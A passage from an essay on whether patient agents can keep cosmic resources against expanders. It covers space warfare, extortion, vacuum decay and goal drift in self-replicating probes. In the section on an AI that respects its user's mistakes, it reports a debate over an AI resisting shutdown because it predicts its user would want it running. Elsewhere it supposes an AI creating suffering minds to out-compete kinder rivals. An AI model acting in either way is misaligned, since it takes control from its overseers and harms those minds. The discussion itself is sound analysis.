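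The beam would also spread. The anonymous critique *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* objects that Millidge's lasers, which he describes as thousands of kilometres wide, couldn't focus on a target a few hundred kilometres across. The standard formula for visible light supports this: a laser 5,000 kilometres wide would cover a patch nearly 6 million kilometres across. Focusing on the smaller target would take an array about a third as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A civilisation that surrounds its stars with collectors might build one, so the beam's spread makes the weapon harder to build but doesn't rule it out.

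The attacker could instead fire solid projectiles at nine-tenths of the speed of light. These can steer as they approach, so they can find a habitat that has moved. But they arrive more than a quarter of a million years after the light from their launch, which gives an alert defender a long time to prepare. The defender only has to make a projectile miss, not destroy it. If a laser changes the projectile's sideways speed by 0.3 metres per second when it is a light year away, it will be off course by 10,000 kilometres when it arrives. A projectile with fuel left could correct its course, so the defender would also try to blind its sensors or make it use up the fuel.

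Invasion is the hardest task for a ship. It must carry fuel to slow down, and its engines point at the enemy while it slows, perhaps for thousands of years. After arriving, it has to build industry from nothing in a galaxy where someone else has already taken the materials that are easy to get.

### What defence costs

To survive the lasers, Millidge's defender has to spread out. It takes the hydrogen out of its stars, divides it among billions of habitats that keep changing their orbits, and treats anything fixed as expendable. This wastes some energy and makes large, fast minds harder to build, because their parts need to be close together. The defender has to scatter before any attack, because it can't detect one until the beam arrives.

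Millidge mostly accepts the objection about soft targets and argues that a careful civilisation can do without them. How much an agent loses by doing so depends on what it wants. A utilitarian whose happy people can live in scattered habitats might lose little. An agent that wants to build one magnificent library wants something an enemy can hit from another galaxy, a weakness that an agent that values only growth doesn't have.

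Millidge's conclusion is also weakest within a single galaxy, where rivals are most likely to meet. There, an attacker's targeting information may be years or centuries old instead of millions of years old, and defenders get less warning of projectiles. He thinks defence keeps only a small advantage at these distances, and expects short wars in galaxies that two groups reach at about the same time. A patient agent and an expander that both come from Earth would begin in that situation.

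He also assumes that the two sides are equally strong. The anonymous critique says this makes the result circular, which goes too far, because attack could still take fewer resources than defence when the sides are evenly matched. But the assumption leaves out the case of an expander that already holds a thousand galaxies and attacks a neighbour that holds one.

Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion with less detail. He assumes that nobody can profitably seize a settled galaxy, because the owner could convert its matter into energy and let the energy escape. The invader would lose the resources it spent on the attack and gain nothing. He adds that this wouldn't deter an invader with goals other than resources. The threat also works only if the invader believes that the owner would destroy its own galaxy, which may be hard for an owner that loves what is in it.

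A paperclip maker would not start a war, because it would lose more paperclips than it could gain. Neither would an expander that wanted to own as much as possible. The dangerous kind of expander values conquest for its own sake. Once no unclaimed galaxies are left, the best use of its resources is to attack, even at terrible odds.

The ratio of attack to defence still limits how much a patient agent can lose. Suppose an attacker must spend ten units to overcome one unit of defence. If an expander spends everything it owns attacking a patient agent of the same size, the patient agent can hold out by spending a tenth of its resources, and the expander is left with nothing. If one unit of attack is enough to overcome one unit of defence, the patient agent has to spend everything to hold out.

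*Space settlement and the time of perils* warns that settlements safe from physical attack could still be sent hostile AI or dangerous ideologies at the speed of light. Millidge leaves espionage and persuasion out of his analysis. He expects mature civilisations to be able to protect their computers, because cryptography heavily favours the defender when the two sides are evenly matched, and he assumes that such civilisations can correct errors in their own values.

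In a video about Millidge's analysis, the podcaster Rob Wiblin concludes that if defence does win, a relatively brief period of settlement will decide almost permanently who owns what. A patient agent could then start on its project once the last free galaxy had been claimed, as long as it kept up its defences and the project didn't have to stay in one place.

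## Methods that some agents will not or cannot copy

A patient agent whose defences can stop an invader may still lose territory to someone who threatens to wreck it. The agent may be unable or unwilling to make the same threat in return, or to copy several other ways of winning resources.

### Threats from those with little to lose

In Christiano's example, 1 per cent threaten to destroy the world unless they get half. The other 99 per cent can't usefully copy this threat, because they have too much to lose. Suppose the small group will carry out its threat if the majority refuses. It is risking 1 unit to get 50, so it gains on average if the majority is more than 2 per cent likely to give in. If the majority made the same threat to get the small group's 1 unit, it would be risking 99 units to get 100, and would have to be more than 99 per cent sure of success.

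Small groups have this advantage whatever their goals, so a few gardeners could blackmail a huge expander in the same way. Goals start to matter when carrying out a threat would hurt one side more than the other. Forethought imagines that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources, but he can't make the same threat to her because she wouldn't mind. A blackmailer can threaten a pure expander only with lost growth, while an agent that cares about animals, people and a library can be threatened in more ways.

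Forethought warns that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. The loss compounds if the blackmailer can repeat the threat. If Alice takes a tenth of Bob's wealth every century, about a third of his original wealth is left after a thousand years. An enforceable contract could limit Bob to a single payment, and a legal system might prevent such threats altogether, but Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to such a system or that it would last.

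Bob's best reply is to refuse. If Alice knows that he will never give in, she gains nothing by threatening him. But he has to convince her of this before she binds herself to punish any refusal. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a similar contest in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If neither can immediately check whether the other has done so, both may do it, and their demands, which add up to 120 per cent, cannot both be met.

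The Center's 2026 research agenda is about making such conflicts less harmful. Bob could give his successor a "surrogate goal", something harmless that it cares about slightly more than animals, such as stopping anyone from painting a certain asteroid green. Alice would then do better to threaten to paint the asteroid. If the talks failed, she would do that instead of harming the animals. Two armies could similarly agree to simulate their war and accept the result.

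These arrangements would protect what Bob cares about but not his share. The Center designs them to leave each side's bargaining power as it was, so Alice could still extract as much from him as before. She might demand more, knowing that a breakdown would do little harm. Bob would therefore have reason to take part only if she kept her demands the same.

### Losing without a fight

An agent can also lose to a reckless rival even if nobody takes a risk or carries out a threat. Wei Dai illustrates this with a game in which two players, A and B, compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and an outcome with no winner at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's at 0.

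A moves first. It can surrender, or press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of destroying the prize. It can also pass the button to B, who then has the same options. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

B would press the button if it got the chance, because 60 per cent of 3 is 1.8, while an even chance of winning is worth only 1.5. A can work this out in advance:

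| A's move | What happens next | Average value to A | Average value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | A wins 60% of the time, otherwise nobody does | 1.8 | 0 |
| Pass | B presses and wins 60% of the time, otherwise nobody does | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2 | 3 |

So A surrenders. Nobody presses the button, and neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Ryan Greenblatt suggested that the kinds of agents he expects would find it easy to negotiate. Dai replied that negotiation is easy in this game too, but that the more cautious player still does worse.

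The result depends on A valuing B's victory fairly highly. A would press the button if it valued B's victory at less than 1.8, or 60 per cent of the value of its own. The game is therefore a better model of two countries that would each build a decent future than of a builder facing an expander. A builder that saw no value in an expander's universe would be as reckless as B, though the world would then have a 40 per cent chance of ending.

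The gains from recklessness can also compound. Suppose a technology raises its owner's growth from 4 to 5 per cent a year, with a 0.5 per cent chance each year of destroying the world. An expander that starts with 1 per cent of all resources and uses the technology for a century will have 2.6 per cent if the world survives, which has a 61 per cent chance. Averaged over both outcomes, its share is about 1.6 per cent, so it gains by taking the risk. An expander that starts with half of all resources would average only 44 per cent, so it should not use the technology. If everyone else copies the small expander, they keep their shares but add to the danger.

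Christiano worries little about recklessness because he thinks it is far easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. He therefore considers the few people who want to kill everyone more dangerous than the many who are careless, though future technology could change this. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Dai pointed out that some people might want an empty universe, for instance to end all suffering. Christiano agreed that they would have an advantage, because they would be glad to destroy the world, while a blackmailer hopes never to have to.

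### A bubble that nobody can outrun

Vacuum decay might let even a very small group destroy almost everything. In quantum field theory, empty space is a state of the fields that fill the universe. This state may be metastable, meaning that it has less energy than nearby states but not the least possible. If a small region fell into a lower-energy state, a bubble of that state could spread at almost the speed of light, destroying whatever it reached.

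A bubble of vacuum decay has to start large enough to keep growing. Creating its surface takes energy but its interior releases energy, and its volume grows faster than its surface. The essay *Destroying the universe* compares this to a fizzy drink, in which the smallest bubbles dissolve again. It calculates that one way of starting vacuum decay would take less than a kilojoule, not quite enough to warm a large cup of tea by one degree.

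Arranging that energy is the hard part. A saboteur would need a great many Higgs bosons (particles of the field that gives other particles their mass) to converge in a precisely shaped wave. Ordinary collisions produce the wrong shape and a lot of debris. Tiny black holes might also start the process, but physicists disagree about this. With existing methods, giving particles enough energy to make one would take an accelerator almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

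Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, report answers from 20 of the 105 physicists they had identified as having the right expertise. On average, the physicists thought there was a 46 per cent chance that the vacuum is metastable and, if it is, a 19 per cent chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could make it decay. Few gave an answer near 19 per cent to the second question; eleven answered 0 per cent, and five answered between 90 and 100 per cent.

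Some of the eleven argued that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, the heat of the early universe would already have done so. *Destroying the universe* questions this because nature has probably never produced the carefully arranged many-particle collisions that a saboteur would use. Nobody can yet test the estimates of the overall chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger decay. *Destroying the universe* puts it at about 25 per cent. Greenblatt, relying on the best-informed people he had heard from, put it at roughly 40 per cent. Multiplying the two averages from the survey gives about 9 per cent.

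A pure expander would have no reason to start vacuum decay, since it would lose its own territory too, though like any agent it could threaten to. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought an impatient agent might start the decay inside its own territory. Rivals who wanted to use that territory slowly would lose interest in it, and the impatient agent could enjoy what remained until the decay reached it. Greenblatt agreed that this was possible in principle. A patient agent couldn't copy this strategy, because it wants the territory for later.

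The danger grows with the number of independent owners. If 20 billion galaxies each had a different owner, and each owner had a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering decay, there would be 20 bubbles on average. *Destroying the universe* includes a simple model in which settlers and bubbles both travel at the speed of light and owners trigger decay as soon as they arrive. In that model, about 45 per cent of the galaxies survive 20 bubbles, and about 1 per cent survive a thousand. Most survivors are near the frontier, where bubbles that start behind them can never catch up. If the bubbles are faster than the settlers, almost nobody survives.

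Copying a saboteur does not help, since a second saboteur only makes things worse. The best response is to prevent sabotage, which someone would have to be able to enforce in every galaxy.

### Refusing to lie or cause suffering

An honest agent knows how to lie, but it can't copy a liar without giving up something it values, so Christiano thinks strong scruples would probably break the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority stepped in. He tentatively expects people's preferences to be mostly compatible with gathering resources and defending themselves.

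Dai suggested a harder case in the comments. An AI's best way of gaining resources might involve creating huge numbers of minds that suffer as they work. It might even choose a cruel method so that kinder rivals couldn't copy it. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure whether this was possible.

The deliberate version has a weakness. If a kind method works almost as well, the kinder rival loses little by using it. If the cruel method works much better, the AI would choose it anyway. So the danger comes from cruel methods that are much more productive than kind ones, and if they raise growth every year, the rival's loss compounds. An agent that refuses absolutely to cause suffering will fall behind. One that weighs suffering against what it could achieve later might use the method and keep up, but it would count the suffering as a loss, which the AI would not.

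Carlsmith warns that the success of free societies is limited evidence that decent behaviour is always more productive, because it covers about a hundred years and only a few of the possible political systems.

Honesty does have a reward, because people prefer to deal with those they trust. Suppose a liar breaks a promise and becomes 20 per cent richer overnight, but its wealth then grows at 4 per cent a year because nobody will trust it. An honest agent that began with the same wealth, and whose wealth grows at 5 per cent a year, overtakes the liar in about 19 years.

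A clever expander will also keep its promises while doing so benefits it, and break one when the gain is worth more than its reputation. The honest agent does better than such an expander only if other people can tell the two apart. They might then trust the honest agent with things they would never leave with the expander, such as the weapons that both sides give up under a treaty.

Better technology could make this kind of trust less valuable. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad, so that groups could trade without trusting each other. An honest agent would no longer have to fear being cheated over anything in the contract, but would lose its main advantage, because an expander bound by such a contract would be just as safe to deal with.

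### Bodies and minds that need protection

A machine working for living people has to keep them alive, because they want to live and may need time to decide what they want and tell the machine. It therefore has to protect them from plagues and ruined ecosystems, which wouldn't hurt a machine that only makes paperclips, though that machine would have complicated infrastructure of its own to protect.

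Christiano thinks that if the danger became extreme, people could go into cold storage and let their machines revive them later. He thinks this would work but that most people would be very unhappy with it, and he thinks it will almost certainly never be necessary. Greenblatt says that keeping up with a ruthless rival might, in principle, mean living in a sealed bunker.

Protection of this kind probably wouldn't reduce people's share much in the long run, because a fixed number of people need a fixed amount of shelter, just as they need a fixed amount of food. The greater harm is to their lives in the meantime.

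Manipulation is harder to keep out than disease. To protect a machine that does whatever Paul wants, Christiano suggests that Paul stop talking to people except in tightly controlled settings, though Christiano doubts that people would accept this restriction.

Paul's machine could instead follow what he would want if nobody had manipulated him. Christiano mentions something like this in the comments and says he has no strong view on whether an AI should answer to its actual user or to a hypothetical, more secure version of her. This approach would require someone to decide which of Paul's changes of mind came from manipulation and which came from learning. Christiano is open to the idea that later generations will be wiser than his own and change their minds for good reasons. But if a computer searched through every possible argument until it found one that made people want to maximise the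 complexity of the universe, he wouldn't conclude that their new goal was probably fine.

Losses from persuasion can compound until most people have changed sides. If 1 per cent of the remaining unbelievers convert to a creed each year, half the population believes it after 69 years and 87 per cent after two centuries. If the creed spreads because it is simple, people with subtler values can't copy its success.

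Simple goals may also make alliances easier. A machine that wants staples and another that wants paperclips could agree on a formula that gives weight to both, and build a single machine to follow it. People who haven't worked out what they want can't write such a formula. They need rules about who controls what they produce together, and these rules may be less efficient.

Christiano suggests that people could hold a lottery. Ten groups with 1 unit each could put all 10 units under the control of one group chosen at random. Each group would still have 1 unit on average, and the winner could act as one large agent. The groups could also postpone the draw until they were wiser, and agree beforehand on what the winner must do for the others. A lottery suits groups for whom ten units are ten times as good as one. A group that needs exactly 1 unit for its library would have a nine-in-ten chance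 of losing that unit, and might prefer Christiano's other suggestion, which is to share whatever the groups produce together.

### Time to think

People who want to work out what is valuable before they settle the universe may lose it to people who settle it without waiting. Greenblatt lists an early race to launch probes among the more serious ways that strategy-stealing could fail. He adds that a rush would make it harder to put safeguards against vacuum decay in place everywhere.

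A civilisation without rivals would lose very little by thinking before it expands. If it thought for a thousand years before launching anything, it would lose about 3,600 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. But if a rival from the same planet launched equally fast probes at the start of those thousand years, the rival would reach every galaxy first, and this single delay could lose the civilisation everything.

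They could avoid this by launching at once and sending orders later, as Shulman suggested. But some decisions may be hard to postpone. In a contest of commitments, the first agent to commit can force the others to adapt. An agent that has thought long enough to predict its rival's demand may find that its best response is to accept it. Dai argues that the amount of thinking an agent has done matters here, rather than how many years have passed. A civilisation that does a lot of computing to win the race might therefore lose its chance to make certain decisions well, even if it postpones them.

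Lukas Finnveden replied in the discussion of Christiano's essay that most thinking would not cause this kind of harm. An agent that designs a better cooling system for computers, for example, learns almost nothing about how to bargain with distant civilisations. If machines did learn something about bargaining during the race that they would be better off not knowing, people could later hand those negotiations to a machine that had not learned it. This would work only if the negotiations could wait, and a rival that had already locked in its demands might not allow a delay.

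### An AI that respects its user's mistakes

People who want to stay in charge of the AIs competing on their behalf can be at a disadvantage. Dai argued in the comments that an AI that defers to its user's present wishes will inherit the user's mistakes. The user may not realise that some resource will be valuable in fifty years, or may reject a plan because it is too complicated to follow. A rival AI that defers to nobody has neither problem. If the user's mistakes make each new plan a little worse, the losses will compound.

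Christiano answered that he had in mind an AI whose user wants something like "make me money, and then make sure I stay in control of it", rather than one that obeys orders like "start a car company". An AI that took this wish seriously would value resources using everything its rivals knew about what was useful, even if the user had never heard of those resources.

Dai thought Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two ways. Christiano seemed to mean small, concrete wishes, such as arranging a meeting for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, when he argued that his AI would be safe, but something as broad as gaining influence when he argued that it would be competitive. Christiano explained that the AIs with narrow aims were only a step in training a more capable one. By "preferences" he meant what the user would want on reflection, which might differ from what she said when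 asked.

This also made Dai worry that an AI might resist its user's attempt to switch it off if it predicted that, on reflection, she would want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people might want to insist, as a safeguard, on AIs that always allow correction, even where they wouldn't prefer this on reflection. He also agreed that the AI would still have to be trying to do the right thing, and that the main way the plan could fail was if it wasn't.

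Christiano's answer works only if the user delegates her planning to an AI, and she then can't check most of the decisions herself. Insisting on understanding every plan would protect her better against a treacherous AI, but it would also leave her more vulnerable to a clever rival.

A strict rule can also fail after the user is gone. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, the AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal, even though one might make its later conflicts less destructive. The developers could avoid this by writing an exception into the rule.

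Clever planning won't help a user who has the wrong aim. Dai pointed out that people may care less about the distant future than they would if they thought about it carefully. An obedient AI would respect that preference, and even a one-time loss of influence could deprive them of much of what the universe might have offered. Christiano shares a version of this worry and is particularly concerned that people will hand their resources to an AI that doesn't share their values because it seems like a good idea at the time.

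### When machines take to some goals more easily

Christiano worries more about AI alignment than about any other exception on his list. If every sufficiently capable AI ended up with the goal of making paperclips, building such an AI would be an excellent strategy, but only for someone who wanted paperclips.

Suppose AI raises growth from 5 to 10 per cent a year. Two agents start with equal shares, but while one can use AI immediately, the other has to wait ten years for an AI that will serve its goal. The second agent's share falls to 39 per cent over those ten years and then stays there. If it never gets such an AI, its share is less than 1 per cent after a century.

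Goals that are easy to measure, such as growth, probably have an advantage, because a trainer can see at once whether the AI is succeeding. A company can check its AI's profits every day, but nobody can check this year whether an AI has improved the distant future. Christiano has a similar but smaller worry about institutions, because most of them depend on their members and are bad at defending themselves against those members.

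In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that current AI models are mostly poor at reasoning about its proposals for safer bargaining, even when given extensive background material, though they help with some conceptual tasks. The Center calls this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns the models' abilities rather than their goals. But an agent that needs good answers to such questions would get less from the same AI than an agent that needs only faster factories.

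A patient agent can respond without solving the whole problem at once. Like the expander, it needs only faster factories for most of the race, so it can train its machines on the same measurable targets. But it would have to make sure that the machines handed over the proceeds when it asked. An expander never has to ask its machines to stop growing, so it doesn't need to make sure that they would.

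## Whether a patient agent's goal survives long expansion

A patient agent's machines may have to expand for billions of years before the resources they gather are used for the agent's goal. Waiting makes sense only if someone at the end still wants to pursue that goal. If the agent's descendants settle the last free galaxy but no longer care about the goal, the agent gains nothing from having kept its share.

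Competition during expansion doesn't favor colonies that keep the original goal. A colony that has forgotten the project gathers resources, launches probes and defends itself as well as the other colonies do, since none of them has started on the project yet. The builder's descendants could turn into pure expanders one by one without falling behind, perhaps without anyone noticing until it was time to stop expanding.

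A goal that an agent isn't using yet is like eyesight in a fish that lives in a dark cave. Blind fish starve or get eaten in daylight, but in a cave blindness does them no harm, and not having to grow eyes may even help slightly. As a result, cave fish often lose their sight over many generations.

### Ways to lose a goal

Copying errors are the most familiar danger. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) raises the possibility that a mutated probe would no longer share the goals of a healthy one and spread like a cancer. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) points out that this could happen even if the people who launched the probes meant no harm. Mutation could also set off natural selection among the probes and produce many species of them, according to *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating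 Probes* (2022).

A goal can also change when an agent deliberately replaces itself with something better. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI that can't prove its improvements correct is practically certain to go wrong somewhere in a billion of them, because each one carries a new risk. To have even odds of getting through a billion, it would have to keep the risk of each improvement to about one in 1.4 billion. Tomasik suspects that the more freely a system can learn, the less anyone can prove about it. The system that approves each successor is also less intelligent than the successor.

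Even an agent that never copies or redesigns itself may change through experience. A machine that has spent a million years working out how to launch probes may come to care about launching them. Similarly, some people who save all their lives for retirement can't bring themselves to spend the money once they retire.

Institutions can lose a goal without anyone changing their mind. Suppose the woman saving for a hospital leaves her money to a foundation. The trustees can't measure the quality of a hospital that doesn't exist, so they judge each manager by how much the fund has grown. The most successful managers become trustees and choose others like themselves. Two centuries later, the charter still mentions a hospital, but everyone with the power to build it has been promoted for growing the fund rather than spending it. A patient agent that rewarded its colonies for the number of galaxies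 they settled could have the same problem.

### How fast the goal disappears

Suppose a patient agent spreads by copying itself, and a fraction u of the copies in each generation lose the final goal and never regain it. If the altered copies multiply no faster than the faithful ones, the share of copies that still have the goal after n generations is at least (1 − u)ⁿ.

Now suppose that each altered copy leaves 1 + s descendants for every one that a faithful copy leaves. The number of altered copies for each faithful one is then

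u/(s + u) × [((1 + s)/(1 − u))ⁿ − 1]

The table shows the share of copies that keep the goal, first with no advantage for the altered copies and then with an advantage of 1 per cent per generation.

| Chance that a copy loses the goal | Advantage of altered copies | After 3 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | 97.0% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 97.0% | 23.8% | Almost 0 |
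| 1 in 1,000 | None | 99.7% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 99.7% | 84.7% | 0.02% |
| 1 in a million | None | Over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | Over 99.99% | 99.98% | 32.3% |

Copying errors and a 1 per cent growth advantage do little harm over three generations, but over a thousand, that advantage can ruin even an agent that copies itself almost perfectly.

Better copying helps much less once the altered copies have an advantage. With an error rate of one in a million and no advantage, half the copies still have the goal after 693,000 generations, and making the copying a thousand times more accurate extends this to 693 million. With a 1 per cent advantage, half have lost the goal after about 930 generations, and the same improvement adds only about 700 more. Errors merely supply the first few altered copies, which then multiply by themselves. (If copying is so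 accurate that no altered copy ever appears, there is nothing to multiply.)

It isn't obvious where an advantage of 1 per cent would come from. A copy that lost Shulman's instruction to create happy lives would be only about a trillionth faster, which would make no visible difference over a thousand generations. For selection to matter, the altered copies must save on something that uses more resources than storage.

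The table also assumes that copies change independently. If the agent instead sends every copy the same updates, and each update has a 1 per cent chance of spoiling the goal everywhere, then after 100 updates there is a 37 per cent chance that every copy still has the goal. Otherwise, none does. The average is the same as in the table, but the agent can no longer count on keeping the goal in some of its copies.

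### Copying without errors

Shulman's main reply to the worry about mutation is that computers can compare redundant copies of their data and use error-correcting codes. He expects this to make lasting mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.

*AGI and lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is about how long a goal could last once AI can do everything people can. In the discussion of the paper, Lukas Finnveden estimates how reliably a computer could store data for a billion years. If each bit has a chance of about 15 in a trillion of flipping on any given day, a single bit has a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting that long. If the computer keeps three copies of every bit and resets them daily to the majority value, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) will still pick up a million or more errors over that time. With five copies, the chance of even one error in the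 petabyte is about one in 10,000. Finnveden would keep all five copies at each of five separate sites in case of earthquakes or careless deletion, so the data would take up 25 times as much storage as a single copy.

A probe could carry 25 copies of its final instruction and still keep its lead. Even if the copies slowed it by 25 parts in a trillion, a rival that started 10 light years behind would have to travel 400 billion light years to catch up, far more than anyone can travel.

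A probe's machinery can deteriorate even if its software is copied perfectly. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, describes probes whose slightly inaccurate tools build slightly worse tools. In his toy model, each generation loses 5 per cent of its ability to function, and copying stops after 45 generations, when less than 10 per cent is left. The probes therefore never get farther than 225 light years from home. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) replies that protecting a probe's genetic instructions prevents such a catastrophe, but Kowald's errors occur in the tools, so those would need checking too.

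Kowald accepts that builders could prevent the decline with better quality control, as living cells do. He thinks they wouldn't bother, because inspections slow copying and people with finite lives care little about stars their probes will reach in 40,000 years. A patient agent does care about those stars. The errors in his model break probes rather than changing their goals, so a pure expander would also have to spend resources on preventing them.

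A poorly chosen safeguard can strengthen selection for mutants. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) considers giving each machine a counter that limits how often it can reproduce. Telomeres, the caps on chromosomes, do something similar in human cells: they shorten with each division and stop most cells after about 50. Cancer cells rebuild the caps and keep dividing, and Ellery finds that machines with counters would be vulnerable to similar runaway growth. A probe whose counter broke would leave more descendants than relatives whose counters still worked. A mutation in an instruction that has no effect until expansion ends would give a probe no such advantage.

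*Lotka-Volterra Models* discusses making probes destroy themselves if they mutate, as damaged cells often do, but the mutation might also damage the self-destruct code. Healthy probes could check their neighbours instead. If they allow small differences, they should compare each neighbour with the original design rather than with themselves, or small changes could add up unnoticed.

### Counting the generations

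The number of generations depends on how far the agent travels in each hop. With hops of 140 light years, as in the example based on Hanson's model, crossing the Milky Way takes about 700 generations. If one copy in a thousand loses the goal, roughly half the lineages that make it across will have lost it, even if losing it brings no advantage. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes need only two or three long flights, so 99.7 per cent of lineages would keep the goal at the same error rate.

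That comparison makes long flights look better than they are, because it leaves out the copying a colony does between launches. To grow from a 30-gram replicator to the mass of Mercury, a colony has to double about 83 times. Three launches could therefore involve some 250 rounds of copying, and at one error in a thousand, about 78 per cent of the copies would keep the goal. The colony can avoid most of this loss by having every new machine copy its instructions from the same protected file instead of from another machine, so that few instructions are copies of copies.

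Long flights also mean that a patient agent can tolerate many errors in total. Suppose it sends one machine to every star in 20 billion galaxies, each with 250 billion stars, and one machine in a quadrillion loses the goal. About five million machines would go wrong, but they would hold only a quadrillionth of the stars. Since there would be no more launches, they could gain much more only by taking territory from others.

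### Machines that change their minds

Error correction protects stored data, but it doesn't stop an AI's goals from changing when the AI reads its instructions correctly and then learns something new. Human goals seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and *AGI and lock-in* acknowledges that the goals of AI systems may be too. If so, new experiences could change an AI's goals without any fault in its hardware.

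The essay suggests keeping the original mind in storage and waking a fresh copy, which has had no chance to drift, for each difficult decision. Several copies could hear the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. Machines that do routine work could return to a tested state at regular intervals, while those that need long experience would work under supervision.

A probe far from home couldn't wait millions of years for advice, so it would have to carry the original mind. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that 100 terabytes would hold a record of the connections in a human brain. Stored at the density of DNA, that much data would weigh about a millionth of a gram.

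One reader of *AGI and lock-in* described a failure that these precautions might miss. A civilisation that wants as much pleasure as possible finds an argument that a new kind of mind would feel twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but the civilisation's AIs all share a flaw in their reasoning that leads them to accept it, so a majority vote among the copies wouldn't catch the mistake. The civilisation could fix one design in advance and refuse to consider others, but that design might be a poor one.

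Finnveden agreed that a civilisation that kept thinking about its values would face this problem. His best guess was that a competent civilisation would usually get things right eventually, by repeating its reasoning under many conditions and having many minds review each argument. A civilisation could also forbid philosophy, but he thought this was a bad idea.

*AGI and lock-in* concludes that an institution could, more likely than not, eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to and pursue its goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions. But this conclusion concerns an institution with no serious rivals, which can take its time over every decision and even stop inventing things if new technology seems dangerous. A builder racing an expander would fall behind if it did the same.

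Tomasik is more doubtful, because he thinks future AI may consist of many interacting parts with no overall goal that anyone could write down and protect. Computers are also much easier to rewrite than brains, so goals might change faster than they do now unless someone works hard to prevent it. Competition may also push AI systems to improve themselves before they have checked the results. He accepts that a goal that became stable would tend to stay that way, like a golf ball in a hole, but he expects so much change before then that the goals that last may look completely alien to people today.

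### The price of staying the same

Checking takes time and resources. Carlsmith noted that an agent that doesn't care what its successors want can skip it. Skipping it gives that agent a growth advantage, which dropping Shulman's weightless instruction would not. If inspections use up 1 per cent of a colony's output, a copy that stops caring about the project can also stop inspecting, and then grow about 1 per cent more each generation than the copies that still inspect.

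An expander that never inspected anything would have the same advantage from the start. If the two agents started with equal resources, the expander would hold about 21,000 times as much as the patient agent after a thousand generations.

An agent that values only growth has a reason to care about its successors' goals, because one of them might start to pursue something else. But successors that do so fall behind, and their share shrinks without any effort from the agent. Selection doesn't weed out a patient agent's copies that lose its original goal, because they can still keep up with the competition.

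In the discussion of *AGI and lock-in*, a reader asked whether using 24 of every 25 units of storage for backups would put a civilisation at a disadvantage. Finnveden answered that it would if all data needed this protection, but not if only a few crucial files did, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. He also thought stability might be an advantage. Cancer harms the body it grows in, and random errors may similarly be more likely to split a civilisation into quarrelling factions than to make it expand more efficiently. If so, an expander would need many of the same inspections, and the patient agent's only disadvantage would be any extra checks its project required.

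The disagreement is about whether what an agent wants will eventually stop affecting how much it gets. *AGI and lock-in* describes conditions under which the world's values might stop changing by default. The conditions are that no major technology is left to invent, people no longer die of old age, and anyone can cheaply build machines that reliably serve any goal and gather resources equally well for all of them. Each goal would then keep roughly the influence it had when these conditions were first met.

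Hanson doubts that this would be enough. In a passage Tomasik quotes, he grants that designers might store an AI's values in a small, protected module, but he expects competition and shifts in influence to keep changing values anyway. The dispute is over whether some goals are harder to pass on than others, and whether that difficulty lasts.

Competition wouldn't necessarily favour complete indifference to what one's successors are like either. A lineage that preserves nothing leaves no descendants like itself, but one that insists on perfect copies may be slow to adopt better designs. The best compromise probably depends on location. On a new frontier, where the first to move can seize a great deal, a colony may gain by trying out successors it doesn't fully understand. Careful copying should do better in settled space, where speed brings smaller gains.

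This gives a patient agent a reason to finish developing its technology before it launches its probes. If the technology is already as good as it will ever be, the probes won't need the billion risky modifications in Yudkowsky's argument as they spread. But if the agent waits too long, a rival could get ahead.

If competition never stops shaping values, a paperclip maker would have as much trouble as the builder, because its descendants could stop valuing paperclips just as easily. The builder's lost territory would then go to agents who want growth or whose goals happen to help them grow.

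### Owners, heirs and machines

Human groups have lost their goals far more often because their children didn't share them than through copying errors, yet Christiano worries little about this. One reason, from a 2014 essay that Tomasik discusses, is that he thought machines could share their owners' values more closely than employees or children do. He also thought that as machines took over more of the work, more of the world's income would go to the owners of capital and less to workers with different goals.

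Tomasik objected that shares would shift because some owners would invest in the next Google and others in the next Pets.com, an online shop that failed. Wars and revolutions would also redistribute wealth, rarely at random. Christiano replied that he meant only that each owner's share would stay the same on average, and agreed that even this would fail if everyone else united to eliminate one set of values. Tomasik was more troubled that the values themselves might change. An owner could keep a steady share on average and still lose everything she cares about if her machines stopped pursuing it.

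An agent's machines would have to stay faithful after the race for territory as well as during it. One commenter on Shulman's post doubted that anyone would build probes with unchanging goals, since their makers would gain nothing from happy lives billions of years later. The commenter also pointed out that evolution might start again after the probes had done their job. If the probes fill a galaxy with people who have children and compete, those people's descendants may change until many of them are miserable. A patient agent that wants such a society to last has to keep preventing these changes after it has won its territory. An agent that wants something that doesn't reproduce, such as a library, has less to prevent.

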